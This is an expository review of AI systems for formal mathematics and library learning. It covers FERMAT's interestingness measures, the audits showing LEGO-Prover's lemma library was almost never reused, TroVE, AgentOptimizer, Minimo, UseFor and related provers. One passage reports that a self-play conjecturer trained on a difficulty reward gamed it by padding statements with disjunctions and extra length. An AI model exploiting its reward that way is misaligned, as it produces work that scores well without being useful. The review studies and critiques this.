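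| Measure | What it scores | Zero and successor | Arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Novelty | How many entries have the same examples | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
| Parsimony | Fewer inputs | 4.94 | 4.85 | 2.56 |
| Applicability | Share of known cases that are examples | 4.95 | 5.71 | 2.89 |
| Comprehensibility | Fewer construction steps | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
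| Equal weight | The hand-designed measures combined | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 | Varies | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o, best of 64 | Varies | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | Evolved | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | Evolved, with a library | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

The evolved measures did best from every starting theory, and on arithmetic they found about five times as many known entries as random choice. They also had more computing time, since a FunSearch or EvoAbstract experiment took about 18 hours on 64 parallel workers, while testing the GPT-4o measures took 6 hours in all. A larger concern is that the final test used the same lists that had guided the evolution. The results show that evolution can fit a measure to a list of textbook mathematics, but not whether the measure would work for mathematics outside it.

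EvoAbstract's library made little difference. On arithmetic, EvoAbstract led FunSearch by 1.57 entries, with a standard deviation of 10.5 across only four runs. From the other two starting theories, it improved faster than FunSearch at first but finished behind. Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute this to "lock-in", in which the library made it harder for the language model to write varied programs. Some of the stored subroutines were also trivial. One from the finite-field run only passes its four inputs to another subroutine. A reuse count that included calls within the library would count this as a use of the second subroutine.

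The program developed addition, multiplication, divisibility and a divisor-counting function from zero and successor. When it started from arithmetic, it reached powers and prime numbers. It found few of the known conjectures. By the time it had defined primes, the theory had grown so large that useful actions involving primes were hard to find.

Productivity is the hand-designed measure closest to a reuse count. It is the number of entries made directly from a given entry, divided by the size of the theory. The paper defines it but gives no separate result for it. The limited evidence about scoring entries by their connections comes mainly from the programs that GPT-4o wrote.

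### Why early entries collect connections

On average, GPT-4o's measures did only slightly better than random choice. They tended to reward an entry's depth (the number of steps needed to construct it) and its connections to other entries. According to Tsoukalas and colleagues, this often gave very high scores to irrelevant initial entries. The program then built on those entries and on what it had made from them, moving further and further from the known mathematics.

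One of the GPT-4o programs shows how this can happen. Part of its score multiplies the number of an entry's parents by the number of its children, so this part is zero until the entry has a child. A definition with two parents, two construction steps and one input starts with a score of about 0.32. Each child adds 0.2, and the fourth takes the score to the maximum of 1. A similar definition with no children would need about 90 construction steps to score as much.

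The paper also offers a second explanation, that this program rewards complexity and so produces increasingly convoluted entries. Both effects could follow from the way FERMAT uses the measure. When it chooses what to build on, established entries have an advantage because they have children. When it chooses what to add, none of the candidates has children yet, so greater depth can determine which one it adds.

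Early entries would collect more connections even if they were no better than later ones. Imagine a library that grows one entry at a time, where each new entry builds on one existing entry chosen at random. When the library has n entries, the average number of children of the i-th entry is roughly

ln(n / i)

With 1,000 entries, that is about 4.6 children for the 10th entry and 0.7 for the 500th. The 10th entry has had more chances, and in the early rounds it had fewer rivals. Now suppose that the program favours entries that already have children, choosing each one with a probability proportional to 1 plus its number of children. The average becomes roughly

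√(n / i) − 1

which is 9 for the 10th entry and 0.4 for the 500th. The early entry's advantage has grown from a factor of about 7 to more than 20, although the two entries are equally good.

Some early entries have many connections because they are useful. Equality, for example, is needed almost everywhere in a theory that starts with it. But even the best evolved measures scored equality too highly, and Tsoukalas and colleagues found that this produced too many redundant or vacuous statements.

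The evolved measures treat age differently. FunSearch's best program from the smallest starting theory includes a bonus for new entries that halves about every 14 steps, while one of the strong EvoAbstract programs for the finite field raises an entry's score as the entry ages. EvoAbstract's best program from the smallest theory gives its largest weight to the number of an entry's ancestors and descendants, relative to the size of the theory, so a program can reward connections and still perform well, at least when it also uses other measures. None of the experiments changed only the treatment of age, so they do not show how much harm the advantage of early entries did.

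That advantage is hard to correct for. Productivity divides by the size of the theory, which is the same for every entry at a given moment, so the ranking doesn't change. Dividing by an entry's age works better, but in the random example the 10th entry would still have over three times as many children per step as the 500th, because it had few rivals early on. Counting only recent uses, over a period when both entries were available, makes the two equal in that example. This fails if the program prefers entries with many past uses, because the early entry then keeps getting more. AGInT's ratio avoids much of the problem, because an old theorem's extra children increase the denominator as well as the numerator. But a new theorem has so few children that one interesting result can move its score from 0 to 1.

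## LEGO-Prover and the audit that found almost no reuse

AGInT and FERMAT scored their discoveries to decide what to build on. *LEGO-Prover* (Wang, Xin and colleagues, 2024) skipped the scoring and asked a language model for lemmas that other proofs could use. It reported a library of more than 20,000 lemmas and a higher score than earlier Isabelle provers on a standard set of competition problems. Later audits found almost no lemma that appeared in the proofs of two different problems.

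### How LEGO-Prover builds its library

Wang and colleagues' LEGO-Prover translates informal proofs into Isabelle. For each problem, it starts with the formal statement of the theorem and an informal proof written by a person or GPT-4. GPT-3.5 then does the formal work in two groups of processes, the prover and the evolver, which run in parallel and share a library.

The prover prompts the model to break the informal proof into small steps and suggest lemmas that might help. These suggestions, which are statements without proofs, go on a list of requests. The system then searches the library for lemmas that resemble the requests or the target theorem by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It adds a few of the closest lemmas to the model's next prompt. The model writes a complete Isabelle file, in which it can copy those lemmas, adapt them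 or state new ones. If a step fails, automated tactics try to repair it. Lemmas that Isabelle accepts go into the library, and the statements of those that fail go on the request list.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a theorem about logarithms. If a ≥ b > 1, then

ln(a/b) / ln a + ln(b/a) / ln b ≤ 0

The model generates requests for two lemmas, x² + y² ≥ 2xy and ln(a/b) = ln a − ln b. The library already contains the inequality, so the model copies it, uses it to prove that x/y + y/x ≥ 2, and derives the theorem from that result. The evolver handles the request for the logarithm lemma.

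The evolver has eight processes and the prover has three. Each evolver process chooses at random between trying to prove a request, with similar lemmas from the library as examples, and asking the model to rewrite an existing lemma, for instance by replacing specific numbers with variables or isolating the key idea. In one case, a lemma about a² + b² = k(ab + 1) became one about a² + b² = k(ab + x). The prompt for a rewrite includes problems from the dataset that the new lemma might help solve.

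A new lemma from the evolver enters the library only if Isabelle accepts its proof and its text is not too similar to that of a lemma already there. Isabelle accepted about 24% of the evolver's proofs, and 9% made it into the library. The similarity test compares wording rather than meaning, so it can let through the same fact with a different proof. In a later run of the system, one prompt contained four retrieved lemmas, two stating that a² ≥ 0 and two stating that x² + y² ≥ 0.

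Neither test depends on whether any proof uses the lemma. The system counts how often the evolver has tried to rewrite each lemma, but only to pick the ones it has worked on least. The system also doesn't train the model. The prompts encourage GPT-3.5 to write reusable lemmas, but the model gets no reward when a later proof uses one.

### The reported gains

Wang and colleagues tested LEGO-Prover on miniF2F, a set of 488 problems from school mathematics and competitions, split equally into a validation set and a test set. Given 100 attempts per problem and informal proofs written by humans, it solved 50.0% of the test set, compared with 45.5% for the best earlier system. Its library grew to 22,532 lemmas. About half came from rewriting existing lemmas, 38% from proving requests and 11% from the prover's own files.

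To see how much the library helped, Wang and colleagues ran the prover without it on the validation set. The score fell from 55.3% to 50.4%, or 12 problems. But this also switched off the evolver, which accounts for nearly half the text the system processes and generates. When the version without a library got 189 attempts, enough to match the full system's total computation, it reached 53.2%. That left the full system ahead by 2.1 percentage points, or about five problems. Later experiments with two other models found that LEGO-Prover's score on the full test set varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a gap of this size could be chance.

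They also read the 135 successful proofs from the validation set. Retrieved lemmas had helped with 24% of them, or about 33. In roughly half of these, the proof copied the lemma, and in the others the model wrote a new lemma modeled on it. For example, the model used a retrieved lemma about the product of 4k for k from 1 to n as a guide to proving a different product formula by induction.

These are uses, not reuses, because the count does not show whether any lemma helped with two problems. One of the published examples of copying looks unlikely to. The lemma states that x + 1/(2x) ≥ √2 for every positive x, and the target theorem was

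2 − √2 ≥ 2 − x − 1/(2x)

This is the same inequality with its terms rearranged, so the lemma only restates the goal. Storing it could have saved the prover from finding the proof again on another attempt at this problem, but the lemma isn't a general tool.

### One lemma in 1,233

Wang and colleagues published logs of the successful attempts from four runs, one for each combination of problem set and source of informal proofs. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) searched these logs for reuse. Of the more than 20,000 lemmas, 1,233 appeared in the prover's prompts during those attempts. Only one of these appeared word for word in the solutions to two problems, and none appeared in three.

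LEGO-Prover does not load its library into Isabelle, so the model has to copy a lemma into its file to use it. A verbatim test checks whether the solution contains the lemma's complete text. This test misses a lemma if the model changes a comment or a space, so the auditors also searched for the lemma's name. They found six lemma names that appeared in two solutions and none that appeared in three.

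The name test can overcount reuse. In one solution, the model kept the name `algebra_1_generalized` but changed the statement from a² + 2ab + b² = (a + b)² to a formula for (a − b)(a + c). The test counts this as a use of the original lemma.

The same researchers reran LEGO-Prover with newer models in *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025). A larger team then extended the work to five models and two other systems in *Is This LLM Library Learning?* (Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026). The table gives their counts for the miniF2F test set, summed over three runs.

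| Model | Share of test set | Lemmas in successful prompts | Used verbatim | Used by name | Reused verbatim | Reused by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 10% | 75 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 10% | 83 | 5 | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 121 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 583 | 13 | 47 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 721 | 56 | 231 | 1 | 3 |

The models were able to use lemmas from the prompt. With Llama, solutions contained 56 of them word for word, but 55 of those each appeared in only one solution. A reward for first use would have covered all 56 lemmas, but a reward for reuse only one.

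That one lemma is the rule that a^(mn) = (a^m)^n. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues call it a successful example of library learning because it is general and useful. Although the lemma was reused, it added little to what Isabelle already offered, since its proof is a single line that calls `powr_powr`, a lemma in Isabelle's own library that states the same rule. With a one-step proof, it has a saving of −1.

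Only one lemma's name, `f_x`, appeared in more than two solutions. The lemma defines f(x) as 5x + 4 and then proves that 5x + 4 = f(x). It is trivial and specific to one formula, yet it would have had the highest reuse count by name in these experiments. Some of the matches may be coincidences because the name is so common.

In GPT-4o mini's single reuse by name, the accepted proof also did not use the lemma. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues read the solution and found the name in a faulty step that the automated tactics had replaced. Counting lemmas in the proof term, rather than in the text the model writes, would avoid this mistake.

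### Soft and semantic reuse

Wang and colleagues had argued that many lemmas help as examples to imitate, which a search for exact text or names could miss. To test this, the auditors measured what they call soft use:

soft use = length of the longest common subsequence / length of the lemma

The longest common subsequence is the longest list of words and symbols from the lemma that appears in the same order in the solution, with gaps allowed. If 40 of a lemma's 50 words and symbols appear in order, its soft use is 0.8. Extra text in the solution does not lower the score, because a proof should contain more than the lemma.

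One problem in the test set asks for a proof that

(2 + 3)(2² + 3²)(2⁴ + 3⁴) ⋯ (2⁶⁴ + 3⁶⁴) = 3¹²⁸ − 2¹²⁸

The retrieved lemmas included the same formula with n factors instead of seven:

(2 + 3)(2² + 3²)(2⁴ + 3⁴) ⋯ = 3^(2^n) − 2^(2^n)

GPT-4o mini reproduced this lemma almost exactly, for a soft use of 0.96, and then set n to 7. The lemma is more general than the target theorem, because it covers any number of factors. But it is still over-specialised, since another proof could use it only if it involved the same product of powers of 2 and 3. A more useful lemma would replace those numbers with variables:

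(a − b)(a + b)(a² + b²)(a⁴ + b⁴) ⋯ = a^(2^n) − b^(2^n)

The factor a − b disappears from the original problem because 3 − 2 = 1. To find the general formula, the model would have had to restore this factor as well as replace the numbers with variables.

Two other lemmas in the same prompt, both versions of k¹² = (k⁶)², scored about 0.7, although the solution used neither the fact nor the tactics from its proof. Because Isabelle proofs share a lot of standard wording and short lemmas match more easily than long ones, a moderate score is weak evidence of use.

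Even with this generous measure, the auditors found little reuse. At a threshold of 0.7, the share of solved problems with a lemma that also matched another problem's solution was close to zero. At the threshold where that share reached zero, 30–40% of solved problems still had a lemma that matched their own solution. The auditors also compared retrieved lemmas with lemmas the system had written but not retrieved. At high thresholds, more of the retrieved lemmas matched at least one solution, as expected if the model was using them. The share of lemmas that matched two or more solutions did not differ significantly between the two groups.

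Checking for soft use cannot detect a lemma that the model has heavily rephrased, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also compared embeddings of lemmas and proofs. A lemma that helped with two problems should be close in meaning to both proofs, but similarity fell sharply between the closest proof and the second closest. Some drop is expected because the second-highest score cannot exceed the highest, so this test is weaker evidence than the others.

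Poor retrieval may also have prevented some reuse. For some problems, the system retrieved no lemma that it also retrieved for another solved problem. A general lemma among the 20,000 could have helped only if it was included in the prompt.

### Turning off sharing between problems

All these tests check the prover's final text for traces of a lemma, so they would miss a lemma that helped the evolver prove another lemma, which then helped with a different problem. The auditors therefore gave each problem its own library and its own list of requests. The prover and evolver otherwise worked as before and could still use lemmas from earlier attempts at the same problem, but not from other problems.

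This is a better test than removing the whole library because it changes only the factor being tested. In their ablation, Wang and colleagues removed the evolver and the chance to return to a failed lemma along with the library, and losing either could have caused the drop in score.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues first compared LEGO-Prover with and without lemma sharing on 12 validation problems, using GPT-4o mini. In each of two trials, the version with sharing solved one more problem. The only shared lemmas it could have used in those extra solutions were very simple ones, such as a² ≥ 0. But the auditors acknowledged that 12 problems give a library few chances to be useful.

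The later test ran LEGO-Prover with Llama 3.1 on the full test set. Averaged over three runs, LEGO-Prover solved 29.0% of the problems with sharing (standard deviation 2.1 points) and 30.9% without it (1.3 points), so the two versions performed about equally. This is the strongest evidence in the audits that reuse did not help, because it does not depend on recognising a lemma in a proof. The test covers only one model, though Llama showed the most reuse by the other measures.

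### Comparison at equal compute

LEGO-Prover's improved scores may have come from extra computing rather than reuse. The audits mainly compared it with Draft, Sketch, and Prove, a 2023 method that has no library. In that method, a model turns an informal proof directly into an Isabelle proof, and automated tactics fill the gaps. Wang and colleagues had compared the two systems by number of attempts, but a LEGO-Prover attempt uses much more computing.

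The auditors used Draft, Sketch, and Prove as a baseline and reduced the number of attempts LEGO-Prover made until the two methods used roughly equal compute. They measured compute by the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) or, for commercial models, by what those tokens cost. The table shows the share of problems solved, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Share of test set | Baseline | LEGO-Prover, equal compute | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | Compute at equal attempts, relative to baseline |
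|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 23.1% | 23.8% | 29.3% | 5 times |
| o3-mini | 10% | 19.4% | 15.3% | 27.8% | 13 times |
| Qwen3-14B | 10% | 20.8% | 15.3% | 30.6% | 16 times |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 35.9% | 17.5% | 25.8% | 6 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8.2% | 15.7% | 29.0% | 6 times |

LEGO-Prover beat the baseline with four of the five models at equal attempts, but at equal compute it was clearly ahead only with Llama. The o3-mini and Qwen tests used about 24 problems each, so their differences amount to one or two problems. The two tests on the full set are more reliable, but they gave opposite results. The baseline solved twice as many problems as LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o mini and about half as many with Llama.

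Llama's result is a real exception, but reuse does not explain it, because LEGO-Prover did just as well with sharing turned off. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues speculate, without having tested it, that Llama is better at improving earlier attempts than at writing a whole proof at once.

Reducing the number of attempts could understate the benefit of a library that needs time to grow. At equal compute, LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o mini had only 17 attempts per problem instead of 100. In Wang and colleagues' own ablation, the library's advantage grew from 3.3 points after 50 attempts to 4.9 after 100. The auditors therefore also gave the baseline more attempts to match LEGO-Prover's full budget. The baseline generally stayed level or ahead. With Llama it remained behind, but the extra attempts closed more than half the gap. The o3-mini runs cost too much for the auditors to extend the baseline far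 enough to match that budget.

A more serious problem is that LEGO-Prover solved only 25.8% of the test set in the audit, compared with 50.0% in the original paper, even though the audit used GPT-4o mini, a newer model than GPT-3.5. The baseline's score was close to the published one. The auditors could not use the original models because OpenAI had withdrawn them, and rewording the prompts five ways did not help. LEGO-Prover may work badly with GPT-4o mini in particular, which would make the comparison run on that model a poor guide to the method. The finding about reuse is more secure because the same pattern appears in the original logs and the new runs.

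Wang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Their paper contains a partial answer, because its comparison at 189 attempts already accounted for the evolver's compute. The 2026 audit overlooks this when it says its authors know of no earlier work on such libraries that controlled for compute. But the comparison was with LEGO-Prover's own prover, not with a method that uses less compute, and the gain was only 2.1 points. In the same appendix, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model often writes lemmas that are too trivial or too specific. The first audit describes their claims as sensible and their ablation as not unreasonable.

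### TroVE and AgentOptimizer: reuse without better results

LEGO-Prover's lemmas were rarely reused, so the audit of that system reveals little about what happens when reuse is common. Two other systems in the 2026 audit are more informative. Both solve mathematical word problems by writing Python programs, and they store functions instead of lemmas.

TroVE, from 2024, writes 15 programs for each problem and picks the most common answer. Five of the programs don't use its function library, five use it, and five create a new function. TroVE adds functions from successful programs to the library and periodically removes some based on how often programs have used them. It does not train its model on reuse.

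On a set of 5,376 problems about tables, programs called the stored functions thousands of times. With Llama 3.1, `sum_column` appeared in 2,326 correct programs over three runs, and `rate_of_change` in 2,230. The same problem can be counted more than once, because each problem had five chances to use the library in every run. Even so, this is far more reuse than LEGO-Prover showed.

Most of the functions were trivial. `sum_column` adds up a column of a table, which takes a single call in ordinary Python. The functions for this dataset had an average cyclomatic complexity of 1.1, where 1 means no branches or loops. The auditors also picked three functions at random from TroVE's libraries. One divided one number by another, one checked whether a number was a multiple of 12, and one checked whether a number was a cube. The third was also wrong, because it tested whether x³ = x, whereas lemmas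 in a proof library have to be true.

Reuse on this scale did not improve results. TroVE solved 57.2% of the table problems with Llama, while 15 direct attempts without a library solved 64.1%. With CodeLlama, the scores were 40.1% and 45.4%. The comparison slightly favoured TroVE, since the direct attempts used about 13% fewer tokens in a trial on some of the problems.

TroVE beat direct attempts in some comparisons. With CodeLlama, it scored 20.4% against 15.4% on precalculus problems and 29.1% against 26.7% on algebra. But in the runs the auditors checked for reuse, no correct program in either subject called a function TroVE had created. The advantage probably came from something other than reuse, such as the attempts that wrote a new function for the problem at hand.

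The amount of reuse also depends on how researchers count it. In the 2024 audit, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found only three uses of TroVE's functions in correct solutions to 3,201 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. The 2026 audit counted all correct programs from the library attempts over three runs, and found 44 uses of just one function, which computes greatest common divisors.

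AgentOptimizer, also from 2024, tests transfer more cleanly. It develops a set of functions on 20 training problems and then makes them available on 80 held-out problems. GPT-4o did call the functions on the new problems, and in one run `execute_math_code` contributed to 21 correct solutions.

The baseline was a similar system that could write and run Python but had no stored functions. It solved 66.3% of the geometry problems, compared with 64.2% for AgentOptimizer, and 63.3% of the precalculus problems, compared with 61.7%. These differences are small for sets of 80 problems, but AgentOptimizer cost six to nine times as much once training was included. Its functions were mostly thin wrappers around SymPy, a standard Python library for algebra, and GPT-4o could already write that code itself.

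For the same reason, a lemma that Isabelle's automation already proves in one step could have a high reuse count but almost no marginal gain.

### Designing a fairer test

The auditors recommend that anyone who claims to have built a useful library report both accuracy at equal compute and how much the system reuses what it stores. Either measure alone can mislead. LEGO-Prover scored higher at equal attempts with almost no reuse, while TroVE made thousands of function calls but scored lower. The auditors also prefer ablations that change as little as possible, like the one that turned off sharing between problems.

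They also propose a synthetic set of problems built from a known library, so that if a system failed to reuse anything, the problems could not be the cause. The problems in miniF2F might be part of the cause, since Wang and colleagues point out that many of the 488 need no lemmas and that others may need methods that no other problem shares. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect something similar of MATH, where standard Python libraries already cover most of what the problems have in common.

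A later experiment suggests that the choice of problems matters a lot. *ProofEvolve* (2026) tested a prover on synthetic theorems, each built from lemmas established by earlier theorems. The prover solved 19.8% of them when its library carried over from one theorem to the next and 7.3% when the library was reset each time.

The choice of problems would matter even more for a system that rewarded reuse. In LEGO-Prover's original logs, only one of the 1,233 lemmas that appeared in successful prompts would have earned a reward for verbatim reuse. Reinforcement learning can do little with a reward this rare. Rewarding a single use would produce more rewards, but nearly all of them would go to lemmas that fit only one problem.

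Later papers cite the audits. *DreamProver* contrasts earlier libraries with its own, which it repeatedly merges and prunes. *VeriBase* (2026), which describes a library for verifying software, repeats the finding that LEGO-Prover showed limited reuse and no measurable gain at equal compute. But LEGO-Prover, TroVE and AgentOptimizer relied on prompting, and none trained its language model to produce things that later solutions would reuse. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggest training for reuse with reinforcement learning and a reward that might be based on compression.

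## UseFor and a Hilbert-system learner: training on usefulness from axioms alone

The language models behind LEGO-Prover were trained on a great deal of human mathematics. Other systems start with only axioms and learn which theorems are worth having. One of these, UseFor, trains directly on a measure of usefulness. It extends an earlier system, Minimo, which never stores lemmas.

### Minimo: hard but provable conjectures

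*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman et al., 2024) describes Minimo, in which one small language model both writes conjectures and guides the search for their proofs. The model starts with random weights and writes each conjecture one symbol at a time. At each step, a separate program lists the symbols that could still lead to a well-formed statement, and the model must pick one of them. Even the untrained model therefore writes well-formed statements, though many are false, such as 2 + 1 = 0.

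At each step of the proof search, the model assigns a probability to every move in a finite list of legal moves. Minimo measures a theorem's difficulty by multiplying the probabilities of the moves in its finished proof, and a lower product means a harder theorem. A four-move proof has a probability of 1/16 if the model gave each move 1/2, but 1/10,000 if it gave each move 1/10. In each batch, Minimo labels theorems "hard" if their proofs are among the least probable 10% and "trivial" if their proofs are among the most probable 50%. It trains the model to write conjectures that match these labels, then prompts it for hard ones.

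The standard rises as the model improves, because a theorem that was hard in one round may be trivial two rounds later. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes interesting problems in Minimo as those just on the threshold of solvability.

At first, the search proved only 10–20% of the conjectures. Minimo also learns from failed searches, through hindsight relabelling. A search that fails to prove 2 + 1 = 0 may prove 2 + 1 = 3 along the way, and Minimo trains on that proof as if 2 + 1 = 3 had been the goal. It removes irrelevant steps and skips any statement it has seen before, because otherwise facts like 0 = 0 would flood the training data. When Poesia and colleagues turned hindsight relabelling off, the model went back to proposing easy conjectures.

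Minimo trained for five rounds of 200 conjectures in each of three subjects: propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. In group theory, the average proof grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 to 9. The average grew less in arithmetic, from 2.36 steps to 3.35. Minimo also got better at proving human-written theorems, although it never trained on them. These were 35 theorems from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and 10 levels of the Natural Number Game, which introduces beginners to Lean.

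Minimo starts every proof from the axioms, however many theorems it has already proved. Poesia and colleagues name this as one of its two crucial limitations, since proofs without lemmas can be exponentially longer. They found that the model mostly made its conjectures harder by making the statements longer. In group theory, where e is the identity element, the conjecture with the longest proof in the last round was

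if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²)))

Multiplying by e changes nothing, so the conclusion only repeats the assumption. The proof still took nine steps.

The other limitation is that Minimo's proof environment lists every legal move at each step, which takes too long when there are many theorems to apply. A library of stored lemmas would make this worse, so the system would also need a way to choose which lemmas the search considers.

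### What a difficulty reward produces in a longer run

The same tendency has appeared in training much longer than Minimo's five rounds. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which had already been trained extensively on mathematics. One copy attempted a fixed set of 3,323 Lean problems. For each problem still unsolved, a second copy wrote a simpler, related problem for the first to train on.

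The prover made eight attempts at each practice problem. The difficulty reward was 1 − s, where s is the fraction of attempts that succeeded, so a problem solved once in eight attempts earned 0.875. Practice problems that the prover never solved earned nothing, and neither did the easiest 30%. Bailey and colleagues multiplied this reward by a score from a third copy of the model, the Guide, for whether the practice problem was clearly stated and relevant to the unsolved problem.

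Without the Guide, the conjecturer began to write statements of the form "A or B or C". Fewer than 10% of the original problems had such a conclusion, but the share among the practice problems rose above 80%. The practice problems' conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Such a statement is true if any one of its parts is true, so adding false alternatives can make the proof harder to find without making the theorem any stronger.

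Without the Guide, the conjecturer wrote more problems that the prover could learn from, but the prover solved fewer of the original 3,323. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the prover would eventually have solved 65.5% of them without the Guide and 67.1% with it. This 1.6-point difference is small, given that they advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. Showing the conjecturer the unsolved problems seems to have mattered more. When it had neither those problems nor the Guide, its practice problems gave no improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning.

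Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, also start from the observation that conjecturers tend to write artificially complex theorems. They model mathematics as a graph in which similar theorems are neighbours, and propose a conjecturer that seeks more diverse training problems. Neither remedy depends on whether later proofs use a theorem.

### UseFor

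*Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics* (Kasriel, Lu and colleagues, 2025) added such a test to Minimo. Its system, UseFor, judges a theorem by whether later proofs can reuse it and whether it makes proofs more likely. The model trains from scratch, alternating between conjecturing, proving and testing for usefulness. The paper's abstract does not give a formula for either criterion or explain how UseFor combines them.

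The two criteria can disagree. Suppose a proof has four moves and the model gives each a probability of 1/10, so the proof has a probability of 1/10,000. A lemma then replaces three of the moves with one citation. Because the library has added to the list of possible moves, the model gives the citation a probability of only 1/20. The new proof has a probability of 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/200, fifty times the original. If a trivial lemma instead replaces just one move, also with a citation at 1/20, the proof's probability falls to 1/20,000, half its original value, even though the lemma has gained a use.

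If UseFor measures likelihood in roughly this way, its second criterion resembles the saving formula, except that difficult steps count for more than easy ones. This criterion would reject trivial lemmas that a reuse count would reward. How well UseFor filters them out therefore depends on the weight of each criterion and on whether a theorem must meet both.

Both criteria also depend on which later theorems the system tries to prove. In Minimo's loop, the model writes all its own problems. If it keeps proposing variations on one strange statement, a lemma about that statement can be reused often and make many proofs more likely, yet be useless for anything else. Textbook theorems would be a better test, and Minimo's evaluation already includes some.

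Kasriel and colleagues evaluated UseFor in the same three subjects as Minimo. They measured "intrinsic usefulness" by how often proofs used the lemmas, and "extrinsic usefulness" by asking a language model to evaluate the lemmas. The abstract reports many useful theorems by both measures, but it gives no figures for the three subjects or for how UseFor compares with the original Minimo.

Intrinsic usefulness is very close to the first training criterion. A high score shows that training increased its target, but even a library of trivial lemmas could score well. The result would be more informative if the same model, trained without the usefulness test, had scored much lower on a fixed set of theorems.

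The language-model judge is a partial check on this because it does not score a lemma by its citations, so it could mark down a padded statement like Minimo's group-theory example. Results from the Guide suggest that a judge can do this, since the conjecturer kept its statements at a normal length when the Guide helped set its reward. But Bailey and colleagues had read the output of a long trial run and rewritten the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found, so the Guide's scores reflected a good deal of human judgement. They also had an independent measure of success, the number of original problems solved.

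A language model's judgement is weaker evidence when it is the final test, because these models are trained on many textbooks and may favour theorems that look familiar. Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, point out that UseFor's judge assesses whether theorems appear useful, which doesn't show whether they help another system prove anything.

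### Credit for use in a random theorem generator

*Learning the intrinsic value of theorems*, a master's thesis by Vallander (2026), tested use-based credit more openly, in a simpler system. Its program derives theorems from axioms by choosing inferences at random, and labels some of the results "beautiful". A beautiful theorem must be short, contain nothing already known to the program, and have enough variety in its symbols. Its score is the number of different symbols divided by the total number, with all variables counted as the same symbol. The theorem F ↔ ¬T ("false" is equivalent to "not true") scores 1, because its four symbols are all different.

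When the program finds a beautiful theorem, it also credits the theorems used to derive it. The direct parents receive the full score. A decay factor α controls how much earlier ancestors receive, from nothing at α = 0 to the full score at α = 1.

Vallander ranked theorems by this credit and gave the top 200 to new runs of the program. The table shows how many beautiful theorems a run found among the next million it derived, averaged over ten runs.

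| How Vallander chose the 200 theorems | Propositional logic | Predicate logic with arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Credit, α = 0.001 | 5,623 | 2,742 |
| Credit, α = 0.5 | 2,318 | 1,592 |
| Credit, α = 1 | 1,703 | 971 |
| Highest beauty | 3,085 | 233 |
| Shortest | 1,852 | 584 |
| Random | 2,240 | 962 |

Crediting direct uses worked much better than choosing at random in both logics. Passing full credit to distant ancestors (α = 1) removed the benefit, which surprised Vallander. One likely reason is that the earliest theorems are ancestors of almost everything, so they receive credit from the whole run, much as the oldest entries do in a growing library.

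This test is circular in the same way as UseFor's measure of intrinsic usefulness, because beautiful theorems are used both to assign credit and to judge the result. It is still a stronger test, since it compares several ways of choosing theorems and uses new runs. Within this system, past use predicted future use. But finding the 200 theorems took a lot of computation that the comparison does not count. In propositional logic, the credit came from 45 earlier runs of 5 million theorems each.

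The credit also did not prevent duplicates. Among the top 20 theorems for predicate logic, three equations appear in both directions, such as 0 + t = t and t = 0 + t.

Vallander then trained neural networks to predict from a theorem's statement whether it would earn credit. The best network was about 82% accurate on a test with equal numbers of useful and useless theorems. When this network influenced which propositional theorems the program built on, the average number of beautiful theorems per run rose from 2,992 to 9,248. Such predictions could help a prover with the long delay in reuse rewards by giving a new lemma an estimated value before any proof cites it.

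### Learning in a Hilbert system

Ota and colleagues chose their lemmas without counting uses. They worked in a Hilbert system, a kind of logic with a few axioms and very few rules for combining them. Theirs has three axioms, in which each letter can stand for any formula:

1. A → (B → A)
2. (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
3. (¬A → ¬B) → (B → A)

The Hilbert system's only rule is modus ponens, which derives Y from X and X → Y. The axioms and this rule are enough to prove every valid formula of propositional logic, but the proofs can be hard to find. Even proving A → A takes two instances of the first axiom, one of the second and two applications of modus ponens.

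The system builds a proof on a stack of formulas. Each action either puts an axiom on top of the stack or applies modus ponens to the top two formulas and replaces them with the result. Whenever the stack contains a single formula, the system has proved it. That theorem becomes a goal for later attempts, and the actions that led to it become training data, even if the goal was a different theorem. From this data, the policy (the network that chooses actions) learns which actions lead to which theorems.

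An attempt can have at most seven actions. Each use of modus ponens shrinks the pile by one formula, so a seven-action proof consists of four axioms and three uses of the rule. There are 3⁴ = 81 ways to choose the axioms and five ways to arrange the actions, giving 405 possible proofs. Shorter proofs bring the total to 471. Many of these fail or repeat a theorem, so the system can discover at most a few hundred theorems in its first generation.

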